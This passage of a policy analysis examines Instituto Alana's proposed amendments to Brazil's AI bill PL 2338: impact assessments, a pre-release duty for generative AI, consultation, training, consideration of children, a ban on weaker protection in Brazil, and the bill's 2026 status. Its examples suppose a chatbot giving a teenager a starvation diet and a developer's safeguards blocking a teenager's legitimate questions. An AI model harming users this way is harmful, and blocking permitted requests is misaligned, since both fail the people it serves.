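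Instituto Alana argued that the change damages the logic of the whole bill. Two other articles support this argument because they rely on a preliminary assessment having been done. Article 25 requires the developer of a high-risk system to share its preliminary assessment with the regulator. Article 16 lets a company that disputes a high-risk label petition the regulator, and the petition must include the company's preliminary assessment.

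The optional version also gives companies a reason not to assess their software. A firm that assesses its exam-marking software and finds it high-risk has to pay for an impact assessment. A competitor that never checks has the same legal duties, but both it and the regulator may be unaware of this.

Making the assessment mandatory seems right if the form is kept short. Most AI is harmless, but Congress cannot easily exempt harmless products, because someone first has to assess which ones they are. The maker of software that forecasts a bakery's bread sales might learn nothing from the form, but it could compare its product with the high-risk list and write down the answer within an hour.

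### Generative AI before release

The largest duty Alana wanted restored was in Article 31, which senators removed on the Senate floor in December 2024. It would have required developers of generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, to identify, analyse and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks before putting a system on the market for commercial purposes. The article listed risks to children's rights, fundamental rights, the environment, free expression, access to information and the integrity of information. In a formal proceeding, regulators could have demanded evidence that the developer had complied.

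Suppose a 13-year-old asks a general chatbot how to lose ten kilos in a month, and it gives her a starvation diet. Nobody built the chatbot to harm her, so the bans probably do not apply, and it may not be on the high-risk list either. But a developer can easily foresee that teenagers will ask about dieting. Article 31 would have required the developer to look for this problem before release, for instance by testing the chatbot with questions a teenager might ask, and to address any problems it found.

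A duty to reduce foreseeable risks is better than deleting the word "purpose" from the bans, because it lets a useful product stay on the market while its developer makes it safer.

Article 31 had gaps, however. A developer that gives its model away might argue that the release is not commercial, even if other companies build apps on it. Regulators would see the evidence only if they asked for it, so a careless developer could release a model first and hope they never asked. The listed risks could also conflict. A developer worried about the integrity of information might block a teenager's legitimate questions about drugs or politics, which would harm her access to information. Article 31 did not settle how to balance the two, so the SIA would have had to give guidance.

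### Who gets consulted, and who gets trained?

Instituto Alana also asked the Chamber to require public bodies to consult the public before using a high-risk system that could discriminate or affect the rights of vulnerable people. The body would have to publish the system's purpose, its data, its technical and ethical parameters, how it works in general and its test results. Pacheco's 2023 bill included a similar duty, which the Senate later dropped.

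Parents could read the school admissions software's test results before the city approved it. If pupils from one neighbourhood did badly in those tests, someone who lived there would probably notice. Without consultation, families might learn about the problem only when their children lost their places.

Consultation takes time, and a city planning a school year may be short of it. But most cities buy such software months before they use it, and correcting an unfair ranking after places have been assigned takes even longer. Police forces might also object that describing a fraud-detection system helps fraudsters avoid it. Alana partly addresses this by asking only for the system's general logic. The result of a consultation would not bind the city, however, so a council could hear objections and proceed anyway.

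Alana also asked the Chamber to add "affected people and groups" to the clause that guarantees industry a hearing on changes to the high-risk list. This modest change would mainly give a parents' association clearer grounds to complain if the regulator heard the makers of an app and ignored the families who use it. Alana also wanted the regulators coordinating the system to have a standing duty to promote consultations and public hearings.

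In its 2024 note, Instituto Alana wrote that securing the rights of Brazil's children depends on listening to them. But its participation clauses don't mention children, and would let a regulator consult only adults about an app that only teenagers use. A few words requiring regulators to hear children and adolescents, in a form suited to their age, would have fixed this.

The request on training would restore another deleted clause. Companies working with high-risk AI would have to train their staff and anyone else who operates the system for them. The training would depend on what those people already know and on whom the system affects, "with special attention to vulnerable groups". Apart from that phrase, the clause closely follows Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act as adopted in 2024. It could matter a good deal in a welfare office, where a clerk has to decide whether to trust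 software that flags a mother's benefits for review. But a company could easily satisfy the clause with a bad online course, because it sets no standard for what staff should be able to do afterwards.

Alana also asked for public programmes to teach "critical" digital literacy. Gomes had left the word "critical" out of the founding principles in 2024. Alana also wanted governments that fund AI to encourage products that make life more accessible for disabled people.

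### Will children use it?

Alana's first new protection would require a company managing the risks of its AI system to consider specifically whether children and adolescents are likely to use the system or be affected by it. Alana suggested putting this in the articles on governance or impact assessment, and asked deputies to consider something similar for generative AI.

Alana supported the idea by quoting Article 9(9) of the EU's AI Act. In 2024 it had instead cited the European Commission's 2021 proposal for that law. Alana's wording is still much closer to the 2021 proposal than to the final Act.

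| Text | What the company must consider | Other vulnerable groups |
|---|---|---|
| EU proposal, 2021 | Whether children are likely to access the system or be affected by it | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, Article 9(9) | Whether the system, given its intended purpose, is likely to have an adverse impact on people under 18 | Included "as appropriate" |
| Alana, July 2025 | Whether children and adolescents are likely to access the system or be affected by it | Not mentioned |

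Suppose a company sells software for marking adults' language exams, but many 16-year-olds sit the same exams because they want to study abroad. Under the final EU wording, the company could reason that its intended customers are adults and that it sees no likely harm to anyone younger. Under Alana's wording, it would have to take account of the 16-year-olds simply because they are likely to sit the exams. It might then discover that the software marks teenagers' handwriting less accurately.

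Alana's version is better in this respect because it starts with a question a company can answer. A developer can usually find out whether teenagers use its product, but it may not know whether the product harms them until it has studied them. The EU version also covers other vulnerable groups, which Alana could have added without losing anything.

The clause does not require a company to check everyone's age, which would mean collecting more data about children. The company has to judge whether children are likely to use its product, and a survey or a look at who buys it would often be enough.

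The larger weakness is that the clause only requires a company to *consider* children. Alana presented it under a heading about impact assessments specific to children's rights, but requiring those would be much stronger. Under the clause as drafted, the exam company could comply by writing one paragraph about teenagers in its general assessment. The public could at least read the assessment's conclusions, if deputies keep the rule on publishing them.

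### The same protection as abroad

Alana's most ambitious proposal would bar AI developers and companies that process personal data from giving children different levels of protection because of where they live. If protection varied between countries, children in Brazil would have to get "the most protective standard available", in keeping with Brazil's rules on full protection. The regulator could demand technical and legal documents at any time to prove compliance.

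The ban would be fairly easy to enforce for features that a company can switch on or off. For example, a chatbot company might block sexual role-play for users under 18 in Europe but leave it available to teenagers in Brazil. A researcher could open test accounts in both places and compare them. The regulator could then ask the company for its settings in both places and order it to switch on the European filter in Brazil. Since the filter already exists, the company could hardly say that it is impossible to build, though it might need time to make it work well in Portuguese.

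Enforcement gets harder when protections differ in kind. One country might ban everyone under 16 from a service, while another admits them with parental consent and strict privacy settings. The ban protects children from more dangers, but it also cuts a 15-year-old off from information and friends, to which she also has rights. The reference to full protection suggests that the strictest rule is not always the most protective, but it does not specify which rule the regulator should choose.

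It is also unclear what "available" means. It could refer to what the same company already does elsewhere, which would limit the duty. If it refers to any standard in force anywhere, a foreign parliament could change companies' duties to children in Brazil without any decision by Congress. That would be in tension with Alana's position in 2024, when it wanted AI development to be sovereign and warned against importing foreign technology uncritically.

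Companies could also respond in ways that help nobody. A firm that wanted to try a new safety tool in Canada would breach the ban on the first day unless it also launched the tool in Brazil, so it might not run the trial. Another firm might withdraw its product from Brazil, and a developer with no office or assets there might ignore the request for documents.

A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. Congress could require any company that runs a safety feature for children in another country to offer it in Brazil within a set period, such as six months, or explain why it would not work in Brazil. The regulator would then compare what a company offers in Brazil with what it offers elsewhere, which is much easier than ranking the world's laws.

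### Would these duties hold back innovation?

Business critics worry about uncertainty as well as cost. A May article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the bill promised predictability but could create uncertainty if deputies left it unchanged.

Some of Alana's proposals would make the law more predictable. A company that must assess its product before release learns early which duties apply, and the regulator is less likely to surprise it later. The double-standard ban, at least in its broad form, would make the law less predictable, because companies would have to follow changes in child protection law around the world.

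The costs would also fall on different companies. A start-up that sells only in Brazil has no foreign standard to match, so the double-standard ban would mostly affect multinationals and Brazilian exporters. The duty on generative AI would be expensive for anyone who trains a large model, but most small Brazilian firms probably build on models from larger developers. The duty could help these firms, since they would have less to do if the developer had already tested its model for risks to children. The assessment and training duties would apply to more small firms, so short forms and free materials from Congress would be most needed for those duties.

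Instituto Alana gave a different kind of reply in 2024. It argued that innovation should serve children's rights because Article 218 of the Constitution directs technological research mainly towards solving Brazil's problems. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats innovation as an end in itself, but it does not help a founder with four employees who has to write the assessment. The practical replies are therefore more convincing.

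### Where does the bill stand in December 2026?

The hearings were meant to end in September 2025, but groups kept sending proposals afterward. In October, Data Privacy Brasil (2025) published detailed suggestions on the bill's wording for the special committee's advisers. By May 2026, the federal government had added a companion bill to create the SIA. That bill matters to Alana because regulators would have to enforce most of the duties Alana wants, and without the SIA nobody could demand evidence from developers.

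A vote looked possible in June, but on 9 June the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled it out for that week. *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (Lins, 2026) reports his reasons: the rapporteur had not finished his report, other bills were blocking the agenda, and the Chamber still had to talk to the Senate. In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would wait until after the October elections. On 1 October, Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) described the bill as still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached.

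The rapporteur's public remarks only hint at what he will propose. In Lisbon in June he argued for a "living law" on AI, according to PB Agora's *Em Lisboa, Aguinaldo defende ‘Lei Viva’ para IA* (2026). A law that is supposed to adapt would presumably keep the open high-risk list, as Alana wants. *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* (Sobreira, 2026) reports that later that month he ruled out adding incentives for data centres to the bill. That should make an agreement easier by keeping a separate argument about tax out of the bill.

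The Chamber has little time left this year. On 2 December Motta announced three weeks of intensive voting before the recess, which is due to begin on 23 December. *Motta anuncia esforço concentrado na Câmara para encerrar votações do ano* (Grandi, 2026) lists the 2027 budget as a main priority. Deputies are still willing to regulate technology companies. In the same week they passed a bill on competition in digital markets, which Motta welcomed (Câmara dos Deputados, *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*). They also gave 16 other bills urgent status, which lets a bill go to the floor without waiting for committees. In principle, they could do the same for the AI bill.

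Even if the Chamber adopts all of Alana's proposals, the amended bill must go back to the Senate, where it began, and senators can reject the changes and keep their own text. They would therefore decide whether to restore the duty on generative AI that the Senate removed in 2024. Some of them may be new, because voters filled two-thirds of the Senate's seats in October 2026.

The new deputies take office on 1 February 2027. The Chamber shelves many unfinished bills when its term ends, but its rules exempt those that came from the Senate, so PL 2338 would carry over. Its special committee would end with the term, and the new Chamber would have to set up another or take the bill straight to the floor. Alana would probably have to make its case again, to some deputies who were not there in July 2025.
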